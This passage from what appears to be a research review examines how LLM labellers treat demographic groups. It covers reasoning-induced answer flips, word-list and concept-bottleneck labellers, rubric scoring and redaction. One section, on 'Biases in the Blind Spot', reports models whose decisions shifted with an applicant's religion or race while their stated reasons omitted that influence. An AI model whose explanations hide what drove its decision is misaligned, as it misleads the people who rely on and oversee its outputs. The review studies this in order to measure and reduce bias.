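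Worst-group accuracy, a labeller's accuracy for the group it labels least accurately, is useful alongside U because guessing can't improve it as long as that group's accuracy is above chance. In the example it falls from 58% to 45%. It also needs an interval, because the lowest of many noisy figures is usually low partly by chance. If a labeller were truly 60% accurate for all 19 identities, with 300 independent cases each, its worst group would score about 55% on average.

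None of these statistics corrects for an unrealistic test set. If a labeller recognises 60% of "low" portrayals of men but only 40% of those of women, and otherwise treats the two alike, the accuracy gap depends on the share of characters who are "low". The gap is 6.7 points (a variance of 11) if a third are "low", and 2 points (a variance of 1) if a tenth are. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, found a similar effect when language models predict income, reoffending or credit default from personal records. Earlier studies had reported promising fairness results on test sets with equal proportions of each group and each label. Balancing the data like this improved the fairness scores by 36% to 138% compared with realistic proportions. In *Show, Don't Tell*, the experimenters assigned the levels of intellect, appearance and power, so the mix may not resemble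 that of published fiction.

### Levelling down

If better statistics showed that a word list is more even across groups than direct labelling but less accurate for every group, it wouldn't be obvious that anyone should prefer the word list. Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that standard fairness methods often do this.

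Mittelstadt and colleagues' main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can flag more borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by flagging fewer white patients. That second step improves the fairness score, but it helps no Black patient and leaves more cancers undetected. Random replacement is a more extreme case because it makes results worse even for the worst-served group. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that researchers usually report only the gap between groups, which makes it impossible to see who lost. U doesn't show who lost either.

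The levelling-down objection targets strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters. It rests on the intuition that a change can't be an improvement if it is better for no one. Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can accept that the diluted labeller is better in one respect but worse overall. Kuppler and colleagues defend equal error rates more directly, saying they see no obvious reason why some people should deserve more prediction errors than others. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that this ignores the harm the extra errors do.

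The best reply to the objection is that evenness can benefit someone when people are competing. Imagine 100 women and 100 men who are equally suited to a job. A labeller rates 30 of the women and 70 of the men as confident, and the employer intervews those 100 people. If coin flips replace half the labels, the expected numbers become 40 women and 60 men. The labels are no better, but ten more women get an interview. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept a version of this argument where one group has an entrenched advantage in access to something scarce, such as funding for college sports. They answer that accuracy in cancer screening is not scarce, because a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing away from another. On that view, the case for giving up accuracy to gain evenness is much stronger for ranking applicants than for checking a novelist's draft.

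Scholars who measure bias in stories have a different reason to want errors to be even across groups: uneven errors distort the comparison between them. Guessing doesn't fix this distortion. Suppose men in a collection are truly portrayed as powerful 10 percentage points more often than women, and the labeller's own bias adds 5 points, for a measured gap of 15. Dilution with s = 0.475 shrinks the gap to about 7 points, but a third of it still comes from the labeller. A word list would help only if it reduced the labeller's bias by a larger proportion than it reduced the true difference.

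Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality targets with minimum rates, so that each group must reach an acceptable level of performance and lowering another group's level does not help meet the target. They tested this on income data, using the share of people in each group who receive a positive prediction. A standard equality constraint raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. A minimum rate raised it for women until they reached parity, without first lowering it for men, although this usually reduced overall accuracy more for the same degree of equality. The equivalent for a labeller of social attributes is a floor on worst-group accuracy. The direct labeller in the example would meet a floor of 55%, but its diluted version would not.

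## Direct labels and step-by-step reasoning

When a model labels a character directly, reasoning first might weaken or strengthen the effect of the character's stated group. The text of *Show, Don't Tell* does not compare its four direct prompts, but later studies have tested models with and without reasoning, with conflicting results on whether it makes them fairer.

### How reasoning can change a label

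A language model writes one token at a time, and everything it has already written influences what comes next. If it reasons first, the label depends on the reasoning as well as the input. For an input x, a piece of reasoning r and a label y,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

Changing "he" to "she" in x can affect both factors. The model may write different reasoning, and it may assign a different label even when the reasoning is identical.

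An invented story reads, "The new treasurer listened for an hour without speaking. Then she crossed out one line of the budget, and everyone else rewrote their plans." A second version with "he" instead of "she" gives the same evidence of power.

Suppose the model, answering directly, labels the woman's power "neutral" and the man's "high". If it first writes that everyone else changed their plans because of the treasurer's decision, it will probably label both "high", which removes the flip. But reasoning can also create a flip where the model would otherwise have labelled both "high". It might write that her silence suggests deference, while his suggests that he is confident enough to wait, and then label her "low" and him "high". Each explanation sounds sensible alone, so a reader will see the stereotype only by comparing the two.

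Reasoning has to come before the label to have this effect. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) asked five models to guess occupations from 420 photographs of faces. One model's explanations gave "smiling" as a reason both for labelling a man an engineer and for labelling a woman a homemaker. But the answer format put the label before the reasoning, so the explanation could only justify a label the model had already produced.

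### Created and resolved flips

Pan and colleagues counted both kinds of flip in three open models of about 32 billion parameters: Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The models predicted from a person's record whether that person earned over $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would default on their next credit-card payment. For each task, the team sampled 5,000 records and used a fixed template to turn each into two short descriptions. The two descriptions differed only in sex for the income and credit tasks, and only in race (White or non-White) for the reoffending task. Each model answered yes or no twice, once with thinking on and once with an empty thinking block inserted beforehand, which made it skip to the answer.

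The nine combinations of model and task gave 41,404 usable pairs. (The DeepSeek model lost most of its reoffending pairs because it usually declined to answer without thinking.)

| | Same answer for both versions, thinking on | Different answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, thinking off | 37,208 | 3,508 (created flips) |
| Different answers, thinking off | 620 (resolved flips) | 68 |

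Thinking raised the overall flip rate from 1.7% to 8.6%, and it created more flips than it resolved in all nine combinations. The models also became very confident in their conflicting answers. In the pairs where thinking created a flip, the probability of "yes" differed between the two versions by an average of 2 percentage points without thinking and 84 with it.

To see how this happened, Pan and colleagues interrupted the model's thinking at ten points and forced an answer each time. When thinking created a flip, the model usually kept its original answer for one version but drifted towards the opposite answer for the other. In a smaller test, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have no built-in thinking, were prompted to reason. This created 614 flips and resolved 82, so the pattern isn't limited to models trained to think.

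### Why the gaps between groups barely moved

Although flips rose everywhere, the demographic parity difference went up only as often as it went down, and it never changed by more than 3.5 percentage points. Both results can be true because the two measures treat opposite flips differently. Suppose that, among N matched pairs, m get a "yes" only in the first version and w only in the second. Then

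$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{m + w}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{parity difference} = \frac{|m - w|}{N}$$

Flips in opposite directions add up in the first measure and cancel out in the second.

On the income task, Qwen3's flips mostly cancelled out. Thinking created 362 flips, of which 186 gave the "yes" to the man and 176 to the woman. The flip rate rose from 2.1% to 7.9%, while the parity difference fell from 1.2 points to 0.6. On the reoffending task, QwQ's flips did not cancel out. In 269 of the 351 flips created by thinking, the model predicted reoffending only for the non-White version, and in 82 only for the White one, and the parity difference rose from 0.3 points to 3.7.

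A person who loses a loan because of one word in their record is still harmed, even if someone else's result flips the other way. Balanced flips matter less to researchers who only compare group averages, although the errors still add noise.

### How much of this is bias?

Created flips outnumber resolved flips partly because far more pairs agreed than disagreed to begin with. Without thinking, the two versions got the same answer in 40,716 pairs and different answers in only 688. Thinking created flips in 8.6% of the first group and resolved 90% of those in the second. Pan and colleagues calculated what would happen if thinking changed the answers to the two versions independently, at the same rate for both groups. For Qwen3 on income, this would give 744 created flips and 18 resolved ones, a more lopsided result than the real one. Any process that changes a fair number of answers should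 therefore create many more flips than it resolves, whether or not a stereotype is involved.

Long reasoning may be sensitive to small changes in wording. Pan and colleagues point out that their models always output the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the flips. But changing any word, such as "report" to "declare", might also have changed the reasoning. They report no test with an irrelevant change, so we can't tell how many of the 3,508 flips depend on sex or race in particular. General instability could explain the near-even split on the income task, but QwQ's 269 to 82 split on reoffending is much harder to explain that way.

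The comparison to thinking-off answers is also flawed, because a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer can hardly flip. Without thinking, QwQ answered "no" to both versions of 4,981 of the 5,000 reoffending pairs, and its flip rate was 0.3%. Across the whole study, thinking raised the share of "yes" answers from 17% to 40%, so some of the extra flips occur because the answers are no longer nearly constant. This doesn't explain all of them, since Qwen3's flips on the credit task rose from 24 to 106 even though its share of "yes" answers fell slightly.

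Accuracy figures would help show whether that drawback was justified, but Pan and colleagues report none, even though all three datasets record what actually happened to each person. Their results therefore can't be used to place thinking on a Pareto frontier of accuracy and fairness.

### Moral verdicts and word associations

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, also compared the same models with thinking on and off, and found that thinking made them more consistent. The test included ten moral scenarios, each in three versions that differed in details such as race, religion or occupation. With thinking, the number of scenarios on which the verdict varied between versions fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1, and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. It stayed at one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

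That is a change in four results out of 50, far too few to outweigh Pan and colleagues' 41,404 pairs. Some of the details that were varied, such as a criminal record, might also be morally relevant. The amount of "thinking" also differed greatly between models, as Claude used 33 tokens on average and Qwen used 2,639.

Unlike Pan and colleagues, Madur included a control in which each model judged ten pairs of scenarios that differed only in phrasing. With thinking on, four of the five models each changed their verdict on one pair, and the fifth on none. The remaining inconsistency across demographic versions was therefore close to what rewording alone produced, though both samples were tiny.

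Apsel and Jones (2026) ran 15 word-association tests 50 times each in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. In one of these tests, a model might have to pair each word in a list about careers and families with either "Ben" or "Julia". A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means no overall lean, and −1 means every pairing goes against it.

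| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative because it comes from the same model with thinking on and off. The GPT row compares two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so other differences in their training could explain the drop. Llama had no built-in thinking and got a step-by-step prompt instead.

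Reasoning made no significant difference when Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words that have good or bad associations but no connection to social groups. They suggest that reasoning may bring out values that developers train into a model, such as avoiding stereotypes. This would help a labeller only if the model also applied those values when the stereotype was less obvious. A story about a treasurer is harder to recognise as a test of bias than a list of career words to divide between Ben and Julia.

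### Questions about a text

Several studies use the Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, which is closer to labelling text. Each item has a short passage about people from two social groups and a question such as who committed a crime. The passage contains the answer in the clear version but not in the ambiguous version, where the correct response is that nobody can tell.

Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025), in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, tested models on the age, religion and nationality questions. They also trained ordinary models on reasoning that a stronger model had written for general reading-comprehension questions, with no material about fairness. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B and a related reasoning model, averaged over the three topics:

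| Model | Correct, ambiguous passages | Correct, clear passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 71% |
| The same, with a step-by-step prompt | 10% | 76% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama | 54% | 77% |
| Llama trained on answers only | 71% | 65% |
| Llama trained on reasoning and answers | 83% | 93% |

Kabra and colleagues conclude that better reasoning reduces stereotyping, but most of the gain on ambiguous passages also appeared when they trained Llama on answers alone. Some of the training questions had no answer, so the model could learn to label questions unanswerable without learning to reason. Compared with training on answers alone, including the reasoning added 12 points on ambiguous passages and 29 on clear ones.

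A step-by-step prompt alone was much less useful. It made Llama slightly more accurate on clear passages but less accurate on ambiguous ones. It made the other two models, Mistral 7B and Phi-4, less accurate on clear passages in every topic. Only the step-by-step prompt listed the possible answers, so the prompts differed in more than whether they asked for reasoning. The scores measure accuracy rather than evenness between groups, because they don't separate stereotyped mistakes from other mistakes.

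Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, measured both. For ambiguous passages, their bias score is the difference between the shares of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers. For clear passages, it is the difference in accuracy between cases where the right answer fits the stereotype and cases where it doesn't. They compared three models trained to think with ordinary counterparts that got a step-by-step prompt. Each cell gives the ordinary model first and the thinking model second:

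| Pair of models | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear | Bias, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 92.9 / 84.3 | 3.4 / 6.6 | 83.6 / 86.2 | 10.8 / 5.9 |
| Llama 8B | 80.0 / 78.9 | 7.1 / 7.9 | 87.7 / 90.5 | 5.4 / 7.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 98.7 / 91.7 | 1.0 / 5.2 | 89.7 / 95.4 | 3.7 / 1.2 |

When the passage contained the answer, the thinking models were more accurate in all three pairs and less biased in two. When it didn't, they were less accurate and more biased in all three. Accuracy and fairness mostly improved or worsened together, so these results show little sign of a tradeoff.

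These pairs differ in training as well as in how they reason. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues switched thinking off in two of the thinking models, and average accuracy fell by more than 10 points while bias increased. Thinking therefore helped those models, even though their ordinary counterparts did better on ambiguous passages. The team also had people read 300 examples of failed reasoning. In 85%, the model repeated a stereotype that the passage didn't support, and in 74% it brought in outside or invented details.

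### What changes inside the model

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested step-by-step prompts on gender questions from four benchmarks, including BBQ. Every question was ambiguous, so "cannot be determined" was always correct. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the prompt made this answer more common in ten, made it less common in eight and did not change its frequency in two. The share of correct answers rose from 43% to 76% for Llama 8B on BBQ, but fell from 85% to 68% for QwQ on a benchmark about socioeconomic status.

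The team then examined attention heads, the components that control how strongly a model draws on each earlier word, in three Qwen-based models. When a model was about to give a stereotyped answer, certain clusters of heads gave more weight to the stereotyped option. Step-by-step reasoning made the weights more balanced overall, but the same clusters stayed active. With or without reasoning, small classifiers could usually predict from the model's internal state whether its answer would be the stereotype, its opposite or neither.

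Pearman and colleagues take this as evidence that gender bias remains in the model and that the improvement is superficial. The classifiers support that conclusion only weakly, because they were predicting the model's own answer, and a model about to answer "cannot be determined" must also represent that choice somewhere. A classifier that could detect a stereotype in the internal state when the answer was unbiased would be stronger evidence.

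Their analysis of 27,308 pieces of reasoning is easier to interpret. The logical coherence of the reasoning had little to do with whether the answer was biased. The only behaviour associated with correct answers was stating that there was not enough information to decide. So on ambiguous questions, reasoning seems to help mainly when it stops the model from guessing.

### Whether the stated reasoning reveals bias

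If biased labels came with visibly biased reasoning, a user could find those labels by reading the reasoning. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two occur together in five small models on BBQ, using a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to judge whether each piece of reasoning was biased. The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was positive for most kinds of bias, but below 0.6 in every case.

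The true connection could be stronger, because both measurements are rough. The team counted every wrong answer as biased, even answers that went against the stereotype, and the judging model makes mistakes. Rajwal and colleagues also gave each model biased or unbiased reasoning that it had written earlier. Biased reasoning made the answers worse and unbiased reasoning generally made them better, so the written reasoning does influence the answer, although it doesn't reveal everything else that influences it.

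Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that models leave out of their stated reasons. They gave seven models matched versions of job, loan and university applications and recorded which changes affected the decision. An influence counted as unstated if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

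In one test, adding a sentence about the applicant's membership in a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. In one of these cases, it called the applicant's debts too high in one version and outweighed by good credit in the other, although the figures were identical. In hiring, several models slightly favoured women or people with names associated with Black Americans without mentioning gender or race. The models cited many other attributes often enough to fail the 30% test.

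Reading a model's reasoning can expose some biased labels, but reasoning that shows no bias is poor evidence that the label is fair. Comparing the model's labels on matched inputs is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how the model explains them.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Task | Main measure | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Decisions about people | Flip rate | Worse in 9 of 9 combinations |
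| Madur | Moral verdicts | Scenarios with varying verdicts | Better in 3 of 5 models, unchanged in 2 |
| Apsel and Jones | Word associations | Net lean towards stereotypes | Better in 2 of 4 model families |
| Kabra and colleagues | Questions about a text | Accuracy | Better after training, mostly worse with a prompt |
| Luo and colleagues | Questions about a text | Accuracy and net bias | Better on clear passages, worse on ambiguous ones |
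| Pearman and colleagues | Questions about a text | Share of "cannot be determined" | Mixed |

The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Word-association and BBQ bias scores subtract counter-stereotyped answers from stereotyped ones, so, like the parity difference, they can miss flips that cancel out. Reasoning could therefore lower such a score while raising the flip rate in the same model. But this can't explain why Madur's results differ from those of Pan and colleagues, since both are counts of changes within matched inputs. The two studies differ in task, model and sample size.

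How much a reasoning model seems to improve accuracy also depends on the result it is compared with. Llama 3.1 8B was right on about 15% of ambiguous passages in Kabra and colleagues' test and 80% in Luo and colleagues', so a reasoning model looks much better than the first result but no better than the second. Kabra and colleagues' test required the model to write "Not in background", while Luo and colleagues' offered "Unknown" as one of three choices and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

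The BBQ studies are the most relevant to labelling social attributes, because the model has to judge what a text supports. An early study by Tian, Dige and colleagues (2023), *Using Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Interpretable Recognition of Social Bias*, is relevant for the same reason. They found that reasoning improved the identification of stereotypes in text more than moving to a larger model did, but they tested accuracy, not evenness. The results from Pan and colleagues and from Arcuschin and colleagues are less relevant because they concern decisions about people, where the record rarely settles the answer and the model has to weigh many details.

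Reasoning is more likely to help than to harm when a story gives clear evidence of power, because such a story resembles a clear BBQ passage. If the story gives no such evidence, it resembles an ambiguous passage, and reasoning could help or harm depending on the model. How often reasoning would create flips in these labels is still unknown, since none of these studies compared a model's labels for matched stories with and without reasoning.

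## Word lists passed to a second model

A direct labeller reads the word "she", and reasoning does not reliably stop that word from changing the label. With a word-list labeller, one model reads the text and writes a list of words, and a second model assigns the label from that list alone. Suppose a treasurer crosses out a line of the budget and everyone else rewrites their plans. The first model might write "decisive, quiet, respected, firm, careful", and the second would have to judge her power from those five words. The list omits the pronoun, but also the fact that everyone else changed their plans in response to her.

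### How much a list lets through

Information theory can make both effects precise. Let X be the text, W the list, L the label, Y the true level of the attribute and A the character's group. The mutual information I(Y;W) is the number of bits by which seeing the list reduces uncertainty about the true level, on average. A list that always settles which of two equally likely levels is correct provides one bit, and a useless list provides none. If the second model learns about the story only through the list, then

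$$I(Y;L) \le I(Y;W) \le I(Y;X) \qquad\qquad I(A;L \mid Y) \le I(A;W \mid Y)$$

Both statements follow from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem. The one on the left means that the label can't contain more information about the character's true power than the five-word list does, however capable the second model is.

The one on the right concerns the group. Women and men in a set of stories may really differ in power, and correct labels will reflect that, so I(A;L | Y) measures only what the label reveals about the group among characters with the same true level. If the list reveals nothing about the group among such characters, the labeller makes the same errors at the same rates for every group. Accuracy is then equal too, provided each group has the same mix of levels, as it does when experimenters insert different identities into the same stories. The per-group variance U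 would then be zero apart from sampling noise.

Neither inequality compares a word list with a direct label. A direct labeller has the whole text but may use it badly, in which case a list labeller can be more accurate. The inequalities also set no limit on how much group information the list contains. The first model has read the whole text, including the group, and may choose different words because of the group.

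### A list that hides the group and one that leaks it

Suppose 100 stories each have two versions that differ only in whether the main character is a woman or a man. The character's power is "high" in half of the stories and "not high" in the other half.

One list writer uses the same words for women and men. It writes "commanding, calm" for 80% of the powerful characters and 20% of the others, and "quiet, patient" for the rest. The second model labels "commanding" as "high" and "quiet" as "not high", so it is right 80% of the time for both women and men.

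Another list writer does the same for men but replaces "commanding" with "bossy" for women. No word on its lists mentions gender. What happens next depends on how the second model interprets "bossy":

| Lists | Second model's reading of "bossy" | Gender information in the list | Gender information in the label | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words for both | – | 0 bits | 0 bits | 80% | 80% |
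| "Bossy" for women | Not high | 0.50 bits | 0.36 bits | 50% | 80% |
| "Bossy" for women | High | 0.50 bits | 0 bits | 80% | 80% |

(The gender information is the amount among characters with the same power, averaged over the two levels.)

In all three rows, the list contains 0.28 bits of information about power, so the leak doesn't make the list less useful in principle. The leak makes unfair labels possible, and whether they occur depends on the second model. In the middle row, the leak also lowers overall accuracy, so hiding the group would improve both accuracy and fairness.

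An analyst can check for a leak by training a classifier to guess the group from the list alone. In this example, the best possible classifier would be right 50% of the time with the lists that don't reveal gender and 75% with those that do. The 68% that Huang, Brahman and colleagues obtained from COMET's inferences is harder to interpret, because their stories may have described men and women doing different things, a possibility that an analyst can rule out by using matched stories.

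Five freely chosen words can hold far more information than the second model would need to infer an identity. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five words from a vocabulary of 1,000, so a list can carry up to 43 bits. Identifying one of the 19 identities in *Show, Don't Tell* takes just over four bits.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Machine learning researchers call this two-stage design a concept bottleneck model. The first stage describes an input using concepts that people can understand, and the second predicts the label from those concepts. Researchers introduced the design to make predictions easier to inspect, and soon found that the concepts could carry more information than their names suggest, an effect they call leakage.

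*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of labelling whether a bird has a grey breast. A person would answer 0 if it doesn't, but a model that gives graded scores might answer 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a grey head, which gives the second stage a hint about the species. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a more extreme case, in which the second stage had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from graded scores for only two concepts. It reached high accuracy, although those scores should have been uninformative for most digits.

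One partial remedy is to round each score to yes or no, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an improvised bottleneck. A word list is similar, since each word is either on it or not. But the first model can still choose between near-synonyms such as "commanding" and "bossy", and a fixed set of yes-or-no questions would remove that choice.

Most of this research is about leaked information that helps predict the label, which raises accuracy but makes the concepts a misleading explanation. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) instead examines leaked information about a sensitive attribute. The study kept only the strongest concepts for each image, trying limits from 5 to 1,000. Models with fewer concepts were generally fairer but less accurate. Models needed a certain number of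 concepts to be accurate, and those concepts also revealed the sensitive attribute. Removing concepts that stood in for the attribute could also improve fairness.

This is close to the tradeoff reported for word lists, and it suggests that list length matters. Nobody appears to have tested whether fairness differs between lists of three, five and ten words for the same stories.

Checking that each concept is accurate doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a stricter test. It trains one classifier on the true concept values and another on the predicted values, starting with the concepts least related to the label. If the classifier trained on predicted values is better at predicting the label, those values must contain information that the true values don't. The same test would detect leaked group information if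 the classifiers predicted the group instead of the label.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one scored almost zero because it predicted the label directly from the image instead of from its concepts. A labeller that showed users a word list but let the second model read the story would have the same flaw.

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, warn that a concept bottleneck "is not automatically less biased". They trained a detector of toxic comments whose concepts were internal features the model learned on its own, and its scores were still affected by mentions of identity. They then added a small set of adjustable weights, or gates, to turn down the features responsible. This reduced the influence of identity but made the detector slightly less accurate. The average change in the toxicity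 score when one identity replaced another fell from 0.45 to 0.24, while F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.708 to 0.698.

### The prompts in the portrayal experiment

In *Show, Don't Tell*, the prompts for the word lists don't mention appearance, yet the second model has to label it. Given a list such as "perceptive, confident, calm", the model might label the person attractive because the list includes "confident". Prompting the first model for words about each attribute would have easily avoided this.

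The sentence-by-sentence version produces five words per sentence, so a 20-sentence story could yield 100 words about one character, versus five from the whole-story version. The sentence-by-sentence version was still less accurate, perhaps because evidence can span sentences, as when a character gives an order in one sentence and everyone obeys in the next.

Reading one sentence at a time may also explain why this version was the most even across groups. If an inserted phrase identifies Victim1 as a Christian in the third sentence, the model describes the other 19 sentences without that information, so most of the words on the list would be the same for every religion. (Gender could be more visible if the inserted details included pronouns throughout the story.) This would actually reduce group information, unlike random guessing, which only appears to improve fairness. But the experiment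 did not test whether the identity could be recovered from either kind of list.

The second model's prompt also defines protagonist, antagonist and victim. The whole-story lists are organised by character name, so the input shows which list belongs to Victim1. The prompt defines a victim as someone who suffers from an antagonist's actions or other adverse circumstances, which hints at low power whatever the five words are. With the plain direct prompt or the chain-of-thought prompt, the labeller gets the same names in the story but not the definitions.

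So the comparison between direct labels and word lists changes several things at once:

- whether the labelling model sees the text and the stated identity
- whether the model reading the story knows which attributes matter
- how many words can describe the character
- whether the labelling prompt defines the roles.

Any of these could affect accuracy, as could the possible change of model between Gemini and GPT-4. A cleaner experiment would use one model and one set of definitions throughout, and ask for words about all three attributes. It could give the second model the list alone in one condition and the list plus the character's identity in another. If adding the identity widened the gaps between groups, hiding it must have contributed to the fairness of the word lists. If the gaps stayed the same, the lost detail would be a more likely explanation.

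### Adjectives chosen in advance

Researchers can also choose the words before any model reads the text. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) did this to label hate speech and counter speech (replies that challenge hate). Social scientists helped them compile more than 200 adjectives, such as "derogatory", "conciliatory" and "sarcastic". The team asked a Llama model whether each adjective described the text and recorded the probability that the answer would begin with "yes". A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, then predicted the label from these probabilities.

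The team tested this on five datasets and measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones. These are the averages over the five datasets:

| Labeller | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, asked for the label directly | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, given a few labelled examples | 0.66 |
| Adjective scores from Llama 3.1, with a trained classifier | 0.69 |
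| Best conventional text classifier, trained on each dataset | 0.71 |

Classifying texts from the adjectives worked far better than asking the same Llama model for the label, although all the information in the adjectives came from that model's reading of the text. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, since the direct labeller made poor use of what it read. But the comparison was uneven, because the classifier had learned from thousands of examples how each dataset's annotators used labels such as "counter speech", while the direct labeller had only a short question. The second model in *Show, Don't Tell* had no such training, so these results don't show that its word lists could have matched direct labelling.

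Performance on new texts levelled off at about 100 adjectives. Replacing the experts' adjectives with a set generated by GPT-4o lowered macro-F1 only slightly, from 0.781 to 0.778 on one dataset and from 0.739 to 0.720 on another. Only 24% of the experts' adjectives had a match in the new set, even counting synonyms.

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues did not measure fairness between groups, although their method could produce unfair results. The adjectives include "Islamophobic", "misogynistic", "transphobic" and "anti-Semitic", which indicate to the classifier which group a post is about. These words are also legitimate evidence of hate, so removing them could make the detector less accurate. The method also uses probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, which allows the kind of leak that Feng and colleagues describe.

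The adjectives also sometimes described the wrong text. In one example, the comment to be labelled was a crude insult, and the post it replied to made a remark about women's bodies. The model gave the comment high scores for "sexist" and "gender discriminatory", which applied to the earlier post instead. A word list for a story with several characters could have the same problem if one character's behaviour influences the words chosen for another.

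### Scoring by a rubric

A rubric, a list of criteria for judging something, is a more controlled way to describe a text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They worked with admissions staff to define 396 criteria covering essays, work history, recommendation letters and academic record. Models from the GPT-5 series scored every application on each criterion, and a simple statistical model predicted the overall score from the criterion scores.

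Isley and colleagues tested how much bias each of their models would pick up from biased reference labels. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ranged from 4 to 20 points per application, as the truth. They then created a biased copy by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points each, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5, and trained the models on the biased scores.

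For comparison, they trained a model on text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a document's content. They measured bias as the average difference in predicted score between a male and a female version of the same application. For a model that predicts the biased scores as well as its input allows, this difference is

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias when trained on the true scores} + 2b \times \Delta$$

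where Δ is the difference between the two versions in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. If the model's input contains no trace of gender, Δ is zero and the model doesn't pick up the added bias. With embeddings, Δ was 0.912 and the bias without any added advantage was −0.67, slightly in favour of women. With b = 1, the formula gives −0.67 + 1.82, or about 1.2 points in favour of men. The measured bias matched the formula almost perfectly. At b = 2.5, almost no women were left in the top 20% of applicants.

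The rubric model showed almost no bias at any value of b. Its top 20% also had the most even balance of men and women and the highest true scores of all the methods tested.

The embedding model predicted the biased scores more accurately than the rubric model did, but was less accurate on the true scores. A model given both the rubric and the embeddings also predicted the true scores less accurately than the rubric model, because the embeddings had helped it learn the bias.

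The same thing could happen with labels for social attributes, where the reference is often a set of human judgments. If readers tend to underrate powerful women, a direct labeller with the same tendency will match their judgments more often than a word-list labeller that isn't given the character's gender. The word-list labeller will then appear less accurate even if its labels are closer to the truth. This can't explain the results of *Show, Don't Tell*, because its answer key was set before anyone added identities to the stories.

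### Why redaction isn't enough

A simpler idea is to remove the group from the text and keep everything else. Isley and colleagues replaced names, pronouns, titles and other explicit signs of gender with neutral alternatives. They then trained a model to guess each applicant's gender from embeddings of the redacted text. Given one man and one woman, it could tell which was which 81.2% of the time, compared with 99.6% before redaction. (These figures are AUC scores, for which guessing gives 50%.)

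Redaction makes the male and female versions of an application identical, so the counterfactual flip rate is zero by design. But a model trained on biased scores can still penalise women through other patterns that reveal their gender. A flip test that changes only names and pronouns won't detect this, so anyone who redacts text before labelling it also needs to compare accuracy between real groups.

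Isley and colleagues did not report how well the rubric's 396 scores predict gender, so the near-zero bias shows only that changing the explicit signs of gender made almost no difference. They also point out that biased training labels can distort the weight a model gives to a legitimate criterion. For example, if women do more public service, a model trained on scores that are biased against women may learn to undervalue that service.

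Leaving out a relevant criterion can also cause bias, even when the reference labels are fair. Isley and colleagues suggest that this may explain the embedding model's slight bias against men at b = 0. The embeddings seem to have missed some relevant facts about academic performance that were correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. Models that had those facts showed almost no such bias. A word list that omits evidence of power could have a similar effect if the second model relies instead on a stereotype that the remaining words suggest.

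The admissions setting also favoured the rubric, because the officers based their scores almost entirely on the kind of information it contained and the experimenters chose a simple form for the added bias. Literary portrayal has no comparable checklist, and readers may disagree about what counts as a sign of power.

### Summaries added to the original record

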